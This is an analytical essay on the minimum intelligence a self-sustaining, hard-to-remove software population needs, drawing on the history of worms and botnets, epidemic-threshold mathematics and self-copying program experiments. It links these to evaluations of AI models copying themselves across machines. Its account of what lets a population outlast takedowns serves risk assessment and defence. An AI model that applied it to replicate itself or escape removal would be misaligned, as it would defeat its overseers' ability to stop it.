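# How Little Intelligence an Uncontrollable, Self-Sustaining Software Population Needs

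## What makes a software population hard to remove

A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself. A chain letter does it through the people who forward it, and some computer programs do it by writing themselves onto other machines. Such programs have troubled the internet since at least 1988. A few have stayed on it for years after companies, police forces and researchers set out to remove them, even though the programs could not learn or plan. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found the worm Conficker on nearly a million machines six years after defenders had cut it off from its makers, who had long since abandoned it.

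People with money, legal powers and expert knowledge failed to remove a fixed piece of code that repeated the same few actions. Software can therefore sometimes persist without much intelligence. How little intelligence would a population of programs need to keep itself going while people try to remove it? This question now has practical importance because AI developers and governments test whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers, and the results are hard to interpret without some idea of what past populations needed.

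### Worms, botnets and takedowns

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person starting each copy. Under the US government definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, it is also self-contained, unlike a virus, which attaches itself to other programs.

A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from an operator, the person or group that runs, repairs and updates a piece of malware after its release. NIST's *Botnet* defines it as managed remotely by a criminal, so a botnet whose operator has walked away is strictly speaking only the remains of one, though people still call it a botnet. A worm can gather the machines for a botnet, but a botnet does not have to spread by itself. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled one that included more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned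 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the boxes came with the malware already on them. If the production line for such boxes stops, nothing replaces the copies that disappear. A self-sustaining population, by contrast, replaces its losses without help from its maker.

A takedown is a coordinated action by police, companies or researchers to disable a botnet. It usually targets the connection between the operator and the infected machines, and leaves the machines to be dealt with later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes such an operation against the Sality botnet in August 2026. Authorities seized internet domains and a security company isolated the infected computers. A nonprofit worked separately to find those computers and tell their owners, who typically did not know anything was wrong.

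An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on a computer over many steps. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A program that sends questions to a model over the internet depends on the model's host, who can close the account. Running the model elsewhere requires moving the weights there too, and for capable models these are usually large files that need powerful hardware.

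### One copy, the whole population, and the damage

Mirai, a worm that infected cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016, was easy to delete from a single device, because restarting the device removed it. The whole population was harder to remove. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) estimates that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) describes another network of household devices, Hajime, whose copies also disappear at every restart. It persists because the devices get infected again.

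Suppose each copy of a program lasts one day and, in that time, starts an average of one new copy on another machine. No copy is ever more than a day old, yet the population does not shrink. Deleting copies one at a time has a lasting effect only if it happens fast enough that the average copy starts fewer than one new copy. By contrast, a program that never spreads is lost when its computer is scrapped, even if no expert could have removed it from that computer.

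Even when there is a way to clean one machine, eliminating a population also requires somebody to find each infected machine and get its owner to act. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 220 customers of a European internet provider who had Mirai on their devices. When the provider cut customers off from most of the internet and showed them a notice explaining why, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone had no observable effect. In the groups that received no notice, 58% to 74% of infections still went away, probably because people restart their devices.

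Reinfection was surprisingly rare. Only 5% of the customers who had got rid of Mirai had another infection in the following five months, although real devices in the laboratory caught it again within minutes. The researchers considered several explanations and found none satisfactory. The low rate is evidence against the idea that a neglected device catches the same worm over and over for years. It also shows that a determined provider can clean up its own network quite well. But cleaning one network barely reduces the worldwide population, and Çetin and colleagues expect few other providers to follow because the incentives are weak.

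How much damage a software population does is also separate from how hard it is to remove. Sality had been active since at least 2003, and in The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, the security company CrowdStrike estimates that its operator used it to steal at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, perhaps in addition to other income. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* puts the damage from another botnet, Qakbot, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some replicators do no deliberate damage. Bontchev's 1990s paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* pointed out that many viruses just display a message or play a tune, and that the definition of a virus doesn't require malice.

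Low damage may even help a population last. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers left infected machines alone because, with the attackers gone, the threat no longer seemed worth the expense of cleaning up. Age alone therefore doesn't show that a population is hard to remove, which should mean that it survives a sustained and funded effort to eliminate it. Sality ran for some 23 years, but CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* describes it as operating "with seeming impunity", which suggests that for most of those years few people were seriously trying to stop it. When CrowdStrike did try, it cut off more than 15,000 machines in what it considered the most complex takedown it had ever carried out.

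### Hard to remove is weaker than uncontrollable

A software population is hard to remove if removing it takes a lot of effort, and uncontrollable if no single action by anyone, including its maker, would stop it. Some famous malware was hard to remove, or at least spread alarmingly fast, but was not uncontrollable. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) recounts how a researcher halted the 2017 worm WannaCry by registering one internet domain. The Russian government used Snake, a network of infected computers, for nearly two decades. Then, according to TechRadar's *FBI takes down Russian malware network used to attack NATO allies*, American investigators studied a sample and built a tool that issued a command that made the malware overwrite its own vital components.

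Most software isn't hard to remove, because its makers provide a way to stop it. Schneier on Security's *Benevolent Worms* (2008) lists easy uninstallation as a feature of a good software distribution system, and notes that a worm keeps going until something stops it. Bontchev points out that whoever releases a virus can't control where it goes next, and that an author who later discovers a bug has almost no way to recall the copies already in circulation.

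The Sality takedown ended the operator's ability to send orders but left the infections in place, so whether it stopped the population depends on what counts as stopping. Losing the operator nearly stops a population that does little without orders, but it may change very little for a worm whose copies spread unprompted. An uncontrollable population, which no single action would stop, can still die out as thousands of people replace their old computers for their own reasons.

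### Where the competence sits

To last, a population has to get into new machines at least as fast as it loses old ones, and keep doing so when defenders change something. Its ability to do this can come from the code, a human operator, the neglect of machine owners, or an AI model.

A programmer works out once how to get into a certain kind of machine, and every copy of the worm then repeats that solution without understanding it. Writing a worm therefore usually takes more intelligence than the worm itself has when it runs.

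A human operator adds skill after the software is released. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that only 9% of the Aisuru botnet's known control addresses were still active after a takedown in March 2026. Within four months, the number of reported addresses was more than double its level before the takedown. The most likely explanation is that people rebuilt the network, since the code on the infected devices presumably did not become more sophisticated in that time.

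Neglect belongs on the list because it reduces the skill needed elsewhere. Mirai got into devices largely because they still had their factory passwords, and Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that "novice malicious techniques" were enough to assemble a botnet that threatened some of the best-defended sites on the internet. Almost ten years later, Censys finds that the same approach, largely unchanged, still works on the same sorts of device. The number of targets has grown. Machines that stay open to infection because nobody repairs or replaces them are the population's reservoir, and a large reservoir can make up for very crude code.

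An AI model could supply the necessary skill while the program runs, by working out how to break into each machine the program reaches. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that copies of such a program have done this in a laboratory, though the experiment was not designed to test whether they could last. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that patching and isolating machines still interrupt the spread of such a worm.

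An estimate of the minimum intelligence needed has to include any human operator as well as the code. Sality, which one of the people involved in the cleanup called "quite old-school", lasted for more than two decades, but somebody was looking after it. Its survival shows at most that old-fashioned code is enough together with a human operator, who supplies a great deal of intelligence. Evidence about whether such code can survive alone has to come from populations whose operators left, went to prison or never existed.

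Because neglect is a fact about a program's surroundings, the minimum intelligence the program needs cannot be one fixed number. Fred Cohen's mathematical definition of a computer virus already reflected this dependence on surroundings. As Bontchev explains it, a string of symbols is a virus only relative to a particular computing environment, and the definition is so broad that a disk-copying program qualifies if it sits on the disk it copies. On a network where every machine is up to date, a program might have to discover unknown weaknesses, while a few simple routines may be enough among old cameras with factory passwords. Any estimate of the minimum therefore has to come with a description of the machines and how well people maintain them.

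### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models, many of them borrowed from the study of epidemics, show how fast copies must spread for a population to survive a given rate of removal, but not whether any real program spreads that fast. Experiments with small programs that copy themselves inside a closed, simulated computer can show how simple a replicator may be when nobody is trying to delete it. The populations considered here must survive attempts to remove them, which is much harder.

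The record of real malware includes cases where people tried hard to remove it. Worms that kept spreading after their operators had gone come closest to a direct test of whether software can survive this without human help. Botnets that returned after takedowns are better evidence of how much human help matters. Researchers write far more papers about populations that lasted or did damage than about worms that died out in a week, so the record can prove that a simple program sometimes lasts, but it is a poor guide to how often. Malware should also be compared with programs and texts that people choose to keep alive, since these can spread without breaking into anything.

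There is less evidence about AI models, and it is more recent. Laboratory experiments can show that a model is able to copy itself onto machines that researchers have prepared, but not that it could last for years while people try to remove it. Experts have estimated the capability a model would need to last that long, but these estimates are only as good as their assumptions about defenders and neglected machines. Evaluations of AI agents measure particular skills, such as obtaining computing power or copying weights. A low score is reassuring to the extent that a lasting population would need those skills, and Mirai, at least, needed very little skill of any kind.

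## Mathematical models of spread, removal and extinction

Epidemiologists have a standard model for infections that leave no immunity behind. It also fits computers that somebody cleans without repairing the weakness that let the infection in. Every machine is either infected or open to infection, and a cleaned machine is open again at once. Let i be the infected share of all machines. Then

di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − d·i

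The left-hand side is the speed at which the infected share changes (the d in it is calculus notation, unrelated to the removal rate). The spread rate b is the number of new copies that one copy would start per day if all the other machines were open. A copy that lands on an infected machine adds nothing, so each copy starts b(1 − i) new ones a day, and all copies together add b·i(1 − i). The removal rate d is the rate at which infected machines lose their copy, as a share per day, so removals subtract d·i.

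The infected share i holds steady when additions equal removals, b·i(1 − i) = d·i. One solution is i = 0. Dividing both sides by i gives the other, i = 1 − d/b, which is above zero only if b is larger than d, so b = d is the threshold for spread. Each copy lasts 1/d days on average, so a copy surrounded by open machines produces b/d new copies on average, and the population persists if that number is above one.

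Suppose b is 0.30 a day, so a copy among open machines starts a new one about every three days. If d is 0.10, the infected share of machines settles at two thirds. If defenders double d to 0.20, that share halves to one third, and if they raise d to 0.30, it falls to zero.

A one-off cleanup is different because it reduces i without changing b or d. If b is 0.30 and d is 0.10, a population that loses 99% of its copies in a single day returns to half its previous size about 23 days later.

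### From insect pests to computer viruses

In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins, who was interested in pest control, modelled a species living in scattered patches of habitat. If p is the share of patches it occupies, c the rate at which occupied patches send out successful colonists and e the rate at which local populations die out, then dp/dt = c·p(1 − p) − e·p. This is the same equation as the reinfection model, written with different symbols. *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (Brightwell, House and Luczak, 2013) points out that the version with chance events also describes both epidemics and populations in patches, with a colony in place of an infected person and a catastrophe in place of a recovery.

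Ecologists have also modelled habitat loss. If only a share h of the patches is habitable, the steady level falls from 1 − e/c to h − e/c, so the species dies out once h falls to e/c, while some habitat is left. For software, h is the reservoir's share of all machines. With b = 0.30 and d = 0.10, the population disappears once fewer than a third of machines are open to infection. Defenders would therefore have to repair two thirds of all machines permanently, but could leave the rest as they are.

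Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the model to computer viruses in 1991. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, sets out Kephart and White's version. A virus crosses each link between machines at a certain rate, and the spread rate b is that rate times the average number of links per machine. With an average of ten links per machine, a virus persists if its rate per link is more than a tenth of the removal rate.

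Kephart and White could compare their models with data because IBM was recording virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, report that after six years fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses had turned up in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) gives part of the reason, which is that many viruses were below the threshold. The successful ones took months or years to become widespread and then levelled off, as the model implies, though at a low level. They spread more slowly than the simple equation predicts, which the IBM researchers attributed to people swapping disks and programs mostly within small groups.

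Individual viruses rose and fell mostly because of changes in the computers people bought. The Brain virus infected floppy disks and declined when PCs began to start from hard disks. The Stoned virus could spread only through one size of floppy disk and declined as manufacturers switched to another. Jerusalem, once one of the most common viruses, nearly vanished after 1991 because Windows had become popular. Windows often failed to start on a machine with a virus of that type, so users removed the virus, sometimes without knowing they had one. White and colleagues, who made antivirus software, concluded that such software worked well inside organisations but did not explain the worldwide changes.

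They also recorded something close to a one-off cleanup. In early 1992, news stories predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy the data on as many as millions of computers on March 6. The disaster didn't happen, but many people checked their machines and found viruses of all kinds. For a few months there were fewer incidents, and then the number rose again.

### Small numbers and bad luck

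The reinfection model treats the infected share as a smooth quantity, which is reasonable for a million copies but misleading for five. For small numbers, mathematicians use a branching process, a model made famous by Francis Galton's question about the disappearance of aristocratic surnames. Each copy leaves a random number of successors, m on average, and then disappears. Each successor does the same, independently of the others.

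If m is below 1, the line is certain to die out. The same is true at exactly m = 1, unless every copy always has exactly one successor, because a line that fluctuates at random eventually hits zero and can't come back. If m is above 1, the line may survive, but often doesn't. Let q be the probability that a line dies out. This happens only if the lines of all the first copy's successors die out, each with the same probability q. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, as it would with many independent attempts that each have a small chance of success, then q = e^(−m(1 − q)). For m = 1.2, q is about 0.69, so 69% of lines die out even though the program is above the threshold, and 30% of all lines end with the first copy.

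Starting with more copies helps, because all their lines have to fail. Conservation biologists use the term minimum viable population for the smallest population with a good chance, say 99%, of lasting for some long period. The branching process gives a rough equivalent for software that is still rare:

| Average successors per copy (m) | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Starting copies needed for a 99% chance of survival |
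|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 91% | 47 |
| 1.2 | 69% | 13 |
| 1.5 | 42% | 6 |
| 2 | 20% | 3 |

These numbers are much smaller than most estimates for animals. Small animal populations suffer from inbreeding and difficulty finding mates, and a program that copies itself has neither problem. A takedown that leaves a few dozen copies running therefore achieves little if m is still well above 1. If m is below 1, a large release can still seem to be spreading successfully for a while. At m = 0.9, each original copy leads to an average of ten copies, including itself, before its line ends, so a release of 10,000 copies leads to a total of about 100,000 before the population dies out.

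How long an established population lasts depends strongly on which side of the threshold it is on. According to Brightwell and colleagues, the average time to extinction for a population that starts large grows logarithmically with the number of machines below the threshold, as the square root of that number at the threshold, and exponentially above it. For a million machines, all infected at the start, with b = 0.30 as before, their formula gives an average of about four months when d = 0.40, about two years when d = 0.31, and about 18 years when d = 0.30. At d = 0.20, even a network of 100 machines would keep the infection for about 28 years on average, and a network of 200 for some 27,000 years. In a finite network, the infection always dies out eventually, but Chakrabarti and colleagues note that this can take as long as the age of the universe.

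A population that has lasted several years could therefore be at or slightly below the threshold, and dying out. The end is also hard to recognise. Brightwell and colleagues show that near the threshold the last phase of an epidemic looks like a random walk, with small revivals and no smooth decline. They find roughly this pattern in the final stages of smallpox, polio and the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone.

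The enormous survival times above the threshold assume that b and d stay constant, so they shouldn't be taken literally. *Large population asymptotics for a multitype stochastic SIS epidemic model* (2021) examines an epidemic whose conditions switch at random. In some cases the time to extinction then grows only as a power of the population size, because one sufficiently long bad spell is enough to wipe out the population.

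### Recolonisation from untreated patches

Levins's patch model also shows why local removal can achieve little. A species can die out in one patch after another and still persist, as long as colonists from elsewhere refill the empty patches in time. An internet provider that cleans its own customers' machines empties only one patch, which copies of the software on other networks can refill.

The effect is stronger when some patches are much safer for the population than others. Suppose b is 0.30 everywhere. On the nine machines in ten that have careful owners, d is 0.60 and a copy has 0.5 successors on average. Nobody looks after the remaining tenth, where d is 0.02, so a copy there survives for 50 days and has 15 successors on average. If copies land on machines at random, the overall average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.95 successors, well above the threshold, and the infection settles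 at about 11% of all machines. The average removal rate across all machines is 0.54, which is higher than b, so anyone who used that average in the simple equation would wrongly expect extinction.

In this example, the careful owners can't eliminate the population by being more careful. Even if they removed every copy the moment it arrived, the neglected machines alone would give an average of 1.5 successors. The population dies out only if the neglected share falls below about 3.4% or somebody starts cleaning those machines too.

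### Networks with a few highly connected machines

The models so far assume that every machine is equally likely to infect every other. In 2001 the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that real viruses could not be understood under this assumption. They analysed records of 814 viruses that the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* had collected between 1996 and 2000. Most disappeared within two months. The rest had typical lifetimes of about 14 months for some types and six to nine months for others, although antivirus companies usually had a remedy on sale within days or weeks. Yet even these survivors infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the simple equation, a virus can hold steady at 0.1% of machines only if its spread rate exceeds its removal rate by 0.1%, which would be an odd coincidence.

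Their explanation was that machines have very unequal numbers of connections. Many viruses of the time travelled by email, and a few machines, the hubs, were in contact with a great many others. A hub catches the virus often and passes it on to many machines. In their approximation, the virus persists if its spread rate per link, divided by the removal rate, exceeds a threshold equal to the average number of links per machine divided by the average of the squared number of links. Suppose 99% of machines have four links each and 1% have 400. The average is about 8, so if every machine had that many links, the threshold would be 1/8, or 0.125. With the unequal links, the average square is about 1,616 and the threshold is about 0.005, some 25 times lower. In the scale-free networks they studied, larger networks contain ever larger hubs, so as the network grows, the average square increases without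 limit and the threshold falls toward zero.

On a scale-free network, even a virus with a very low spread rate survives, though on few machines. If each machine has six links on average and the spread rate per link is a twentieth of the removal rate, the virus persists on about 0.25% of machines, whereas it would die out on a uniform network. This would explain why some viruses are both rare and long-lived, without assuming that their spread rates happen to be just above the minimum needed to survive.

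Several later papers limited the result. Real networks are finite, so they do have a threshold. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani themselves calculated that in a network of around 10,000 machines it is still only about a tenth of the threshold in a uniform model. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) also warns that uniform models can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* raises a more serious difficulty, which is that a finite threshold returns if the network is highly clustered, as the internet is. This may be because hubs in such networks have fewer direct links to each other. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that the physicists' formula was inaccurate for many networks because it uses only the number of links machines have, not which machines are linked.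 They derived a threshold for any given network from its full table of links.

The epidemiologist Alun Lloyd objected, in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, that the result relied on machines catching the same virus again after a cure. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, proved that with reinfection the threshold is zero even on networks whose hubs have far fewer connections, for which the physicists had calculated a positive one. The virus persists because a hub that loses its copy can catch it again from neighbours it infected, before they have all been cleaned. Without reinfection, the threshold on the same networks is positive.

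Hubs matter only if a copy on a hub can use all of the hub's links. In *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, Yang, Wang and colleagues modeled spread without reinfection, with every machine contacting the same fixed number of others at each step. The threshold depended on that number and not on the shape of the network. The uniform model probably fits better for worms that try internet addresses at random instead of following anyone's contacts.

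If a population does depend on hubs, defenders can exploit that by protecting the hubs. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections on a uniform network and a scale-free one. On the uniform network, protecting about 39% of machines at random ended the infection. On the scale-free network, random protection had to cover nearly every machine to work, but protecting the best-connected 16% was enough. On a real map of 6,313 parts of the internet, protecting a random quarter cut the infected share by less than half, while protecting a very small number of hubs eliminated the infection.

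*Halting viruses in scale-free networks* shows that even a weak preference for curing well-connected machines restores a finite threshold, so defenders don't need a perfect list of hubs. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) describes a method that needs no map of the network. Defenders pick machines at random and protect one neighbour of each, since a neighbour is more likely than a random machine to be a hub. Somebody still needs the authority to protect these machines, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani admitted that it was not easy to see how an organisation with that authority would operate on the internet. If a worm lives on millions of similar household devices, there may be no hubs worth protecting.

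### Where intelligence comes in

None of these equations has a term for intelligence. A program's skill can affect its survival only by raising b or lowering d, and other things also affect those two numbers. The spread rate b is roughly the number of attempts a copy makes per day times the chance that each succeeds. A crude program that makes 100 attempts a day with a 0.3% chance each has the same b, 0.30, as a clever one that makes a single attempt a day with a 30% chance. A program can have a low d because it hides well or because nobody is looking for it. The Form virus was no more ingenious than Stoned, but it became the most common virus in the world by the end of 1993, largely because it could infect any kind of floppy disk.

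Greater skill can even hinder spread. A program that has to carry a large AI model can run only on powerful machines, which shrinks its reservoir. However often its attacks succeed, b will be low if few of the machines it attacks can host another copy.

I think the inference holds for constant rates, but real rates change, and there intelligence could matter more than the equations suggest.

When owners repair the weakness that a program exploits, its spread rate falls permanently unless it can find another weakness, which might restore the rate. A program that cannot change therefore needs a supply of new vulnerable machines. *Mechanisms of recoverable prevalence and extinction of viruses* models a growing network, in which extinction depends on the rates of growth, infection and immunisation. If no new vulnerable machines appear and cured machines stay immune, the infection runs out of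 targets however fast it spreads.

The equations also assume that copies disappear independently of each other. Identical copies often disappear together, because whatever stops one may stop them all. For example, a researcher halted WannaCry by registering a domain. Such an event can end a population within hours, even one well above the threshold. Variety among the copies would protect against this, and the ability to adapt might too, but an average spread rate doesn't measure either.

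The assumption that a cleaned machine can be reinfected immediately is also doubtful, because Mirai rarely came back to homes that had got rid of it. A model in which most cleaned machines leave the pool of vulnerable machines and new ones replace them might describe household devices better.

Defenders also react to how many infections they see. Suppose d is 0.10 when infections are very rare and rises by 0.10 for every percentage point of machines infected. With b = 0.30, the steady level of infection is about 2%, compared with 67% if d stayed at 0.10. But the threshold for extinction is the same, because d falls back to 0.10 as the infection becomes rare. Extinction requires d to stay above b even when infections are very rare, which is when providers have the least reason to pay for removal. People's own precautions can do better in some models. In *A Self-Organized Method for Computing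 the Epidemic Threshold in Computer Networks* (2018), an epidemic can be stopped if everyone takes strong enough precautions, though on some networks with hubs even awareness of the risk isn't enough.

Applying these models to a real worm requires values for b and d, which a count of infected machines doesn't supply. A steady level of one third fits both b = 0.30 with d = 0.20 and b = 0.03 with d = 0.02. To tell these apart, researchers have to watch the population while it is growing or recovering from a cleanup, because the first pair of values gives initial growth of about 10% a day and the second about 1%.

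## Experiments with self-copying programs in closed computer worlds

A program must be able to copy itself before it can have a spread rate. Researchers have used simulated computers that the programs cannot leave to study how much self-copying requires. Theoretical work on self-copying preceded these experiments.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann discussed a puzzle about reproduction. Living things reproduce, but it seems that a machine could not build its own equal. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it needs a full description of each part as well as the means to make it. This suggests that complexity should fall from one generation to the next. To build its equal, a machine would apparently have to contain a description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on without end.

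His solution, in the lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, combines three machines. The constructor A builds any machine whose description it receives. The copier B duplicates any description without interpreting it. The controller C operates the other two in the right order. The description of a machine X is written φ(X). When the combined machine A + B + C receives φ(A + B + C), the constructor builds a new A + B + C from the description, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine and releases it, so that there are now two machines, each with its own description.

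The description covers only A + B + C and not itself, which avoids the endless regress. The new machine gets its description by copying, and none of the three machines has to understand what it is making. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, the fundamental feature of the design is that the description is used both as instructions and as something to copy without interpreting it.

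Such a machine could still be very large. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966, edited by Arthur Burks), von Neumann guessed that the minimum number of parts was probably "in the millions" if there were one or two dozen kinds of simple parts. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* point out that he wanted a machine that could also evolve, and that he knew there were simpler ways to replicate, so his guess is not an estimate for the simplest possible copier. He mentioned growing crystals, which reproduce themselves by any naive definition. He also assumed that his machine floated among a practically unlimited supply of parts.

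Software needs much less to copy itself, because a program in a computer's memory is already a string of symbols. The string can serve as its own description, and copying it produces a working program without a constructor.

### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of this kind for a simulated computer called Tierra. As Ray explained in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), it was 80 instructions long, and 48 of them only marked places in the code. The program found the markers at its beginning and end, used them to calculate its length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy as a separate program. Ray wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no function beyond copying itself.

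Tierra's memory had room for about 60,000 instructions, and the programs in it took turns on the processor. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that had caused many errors. The simulator also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents.

A single ancestor soon filled the memory with about 375 copies. Programs of only 45 instructions typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. One flipped bit could produce them by turning the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error measured its own length as 45 and left the copying routine out of its offspring.

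The short offspring could not copy themselves alone, but they multiplied by running the copying routine of any complete program nearby. Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code but not to overwrite it. Ray called the short programs parasites. They were 44% shorter than the ancestor, so they were quicker to copy and began to displace it. When complete programs became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and their numbers fell, which let the complete programs recover.

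In some runs, 79-instruction programs took over, and the 45-instruction parasites could not exploit them. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite then invaded. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against one of the resistant programs, and only one established itself. Evolution also made copying more efficient. The smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

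None of this required any program to have a goal. Ray did not score the programs or reward particular behaviour. Code that led to more copies of itself became more common. "Parasite" and "immunity" describe effects on the numbers of programs. The original parasite was a damaged copy that happened to work among intact neighbours.

The 51-instruction parasite is especially relevant to hard-to-remove software because it got around a defence without anyone designing it to. Given many copies and enough time, random errors can apparently produce some results that would otherwise require intelligence. However, Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate errors, and he expected almost any random change to ordinary machine code to break the program. Even in Tierra, errors could wipe out a population. Two populations died out after their programs grew so long that hardly any could be copied accurately,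 and another died out when the mutation rate was raised sharply.

Avida, a later system, also started from a handwritten self-copying program, but its experimenters could reward abilities other than copying. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), programs that performed any of nine simple logical operations got more processor time and so reproduced faster. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) reports that Avida programs often evolved complex logical functions by building on simpler ones, provided that the simpler ones also brought an advantage. The programs could copy themselves before they had any of these logical abilities, which developed because the experimenters rewarded them.

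### Copiers from random code

Both systems began with a human-written program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether copying could start without one. They filled a simulated memory with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In their main language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions.

In each round, the simulator paired the programs at random. It joined each pair into one string, ran the string for a limited number of steps and split it back into two. While running, the code could change any part of the joined string, including itself. The simulator also changed a few bytes at random, but it did not add programs or favour any. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

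The researchers had too many programs to search for copiers by eye, so they used a text compressor. They measured H − K/n, where H is the information per byte expected from the frequencies of the byte values alone, K is the compressed size of the whole memory, and n is the memory's uncompressed length in bytes. This measure is close to zero for random bytes, which hardly compress, and jumps when copies of one program fill the memory, because repeated content compresses well.

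They also gave each of the roughly eight million bytes its own invisible label at the start, and whenever a program copied a byte, the label was copied with it. Without a takeover, the number of different labels gradually fell to about three million. In a takeover, it dropped suddenly, and a few labels came to dominate. In one run, the researchers followed labels backwards and traced the takeover to a single program in round 2,355.

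Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations, and they happened in only three in 1,000 runs of 128 rounds, so few copiers can have been present from the start. But a copier must survive as well as appear to take over. When the researchers put one handwritten copier into a random memory, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. A new copier is often overwritten by the program it meets, just as a single worm's line can die out by chance even above the spread threshold.

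Two of the same researchers later helped to separate appearance from survival. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests one program at a time. It runs the program next to random bytes, repeats this with the resulting copy for five generations, and does the whole thing several times to check that most of the bytes come through. They then compared several ways of finding a copier:

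| Source of the programs | Average number tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| Programs that run and modify each other in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

Drawing random strings from a better mix of bytes found copiers faster than letting programs interact, so interaction was not an especially good way to find them. It was necessary only for a copier to spread. This is better evidence about how copiers first appear than the earlier takeover counts. It also fits a result by the computer scientist John Koza, who found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

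A chance of one in 29 million is slightly worse than the chance of guessing three random bytes correctly. Someone who couldn't program could find a copier in this language with only a computer to generate random strings and a way to recognise a copier among them. Copying therefore requires no intelligence, either in the program or in whatever produced it.

How easily a copier arises depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. Copiers also arose among random programs for a simulated Z80, a real processor. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, in which the shortest copier the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes. A variant that allowed a 25-byte copier also produced none. When the researchers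 inserted a handwritten copier in either version, it often took over quickly.

More complex copiers don't necessarily last longer, either. In an older system called Coreworld, copiers made of just two instructions often took over, while a more complex one that the experimenters inserted died out because of its copying errors.

### Core War and programs with opponents

In Core War, a game from 1984, players write short programs that share the memory of a simulated computer, each designed to make the others crash and be the last one running. One common strategy is for a program to copy itself around the memory. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write such programs and modify them over many generations, keeping those that fought best.

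When the model wrote a program in a single attempt, that program beat an average of only 1.7% of 294 human-written programs. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of modification and selection against each human-written program separately. The resulting programs collectively beat or drew with 96.3% of the human-written programs, but individually they beat or drew with an average of only 27.9%.

In another experiment, each new program had to fight the winners of earlier rounds. Over successive rounds, the programs did better against human-written programs they had not fought before, and one evolved program beat about 80% of the human-written ones. Runs with different starting programs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied.

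The language model supplied skill only while the programs were being written, as a human programmer does for a worm. It took no part in the fights, and the finished programs could not learn. Much of the improvement came from trial and selection, since larger language models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests. A fixed program can therefore cope with unfamiliar opponents if it was developed against enough different ones, but a program developed against a single opponent is usually brittle.

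### Free processor time, identical machines and no defenders

These worlds supply things that a program on the internet has to obtain for itself. Ray acknowledged that Tierra handed out processor time fairly evenly and that memory was uniform and always available. A worm also gets processor time once it has infected a camera or router, so that difference matters less than it may seem. The uniformity is somewhat realistic too, since factory passwords left many different devices open to Mirai.

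A more serious difference is that a program on a real network would need a password or a software flaw to get into another machine. In *Computational Life*, the simulator puts two programs side by side and lets each overwrite the other, so a copier never has to break in. The lower bound of zero intelligence therefore applies to copying but not to getting in, because somebody or something has to find the weakness.

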